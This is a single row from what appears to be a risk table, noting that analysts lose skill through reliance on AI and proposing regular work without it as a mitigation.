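| Analysts do worse without the AI than before it arrived | Loss of skill | Schedule regular work without the AI |
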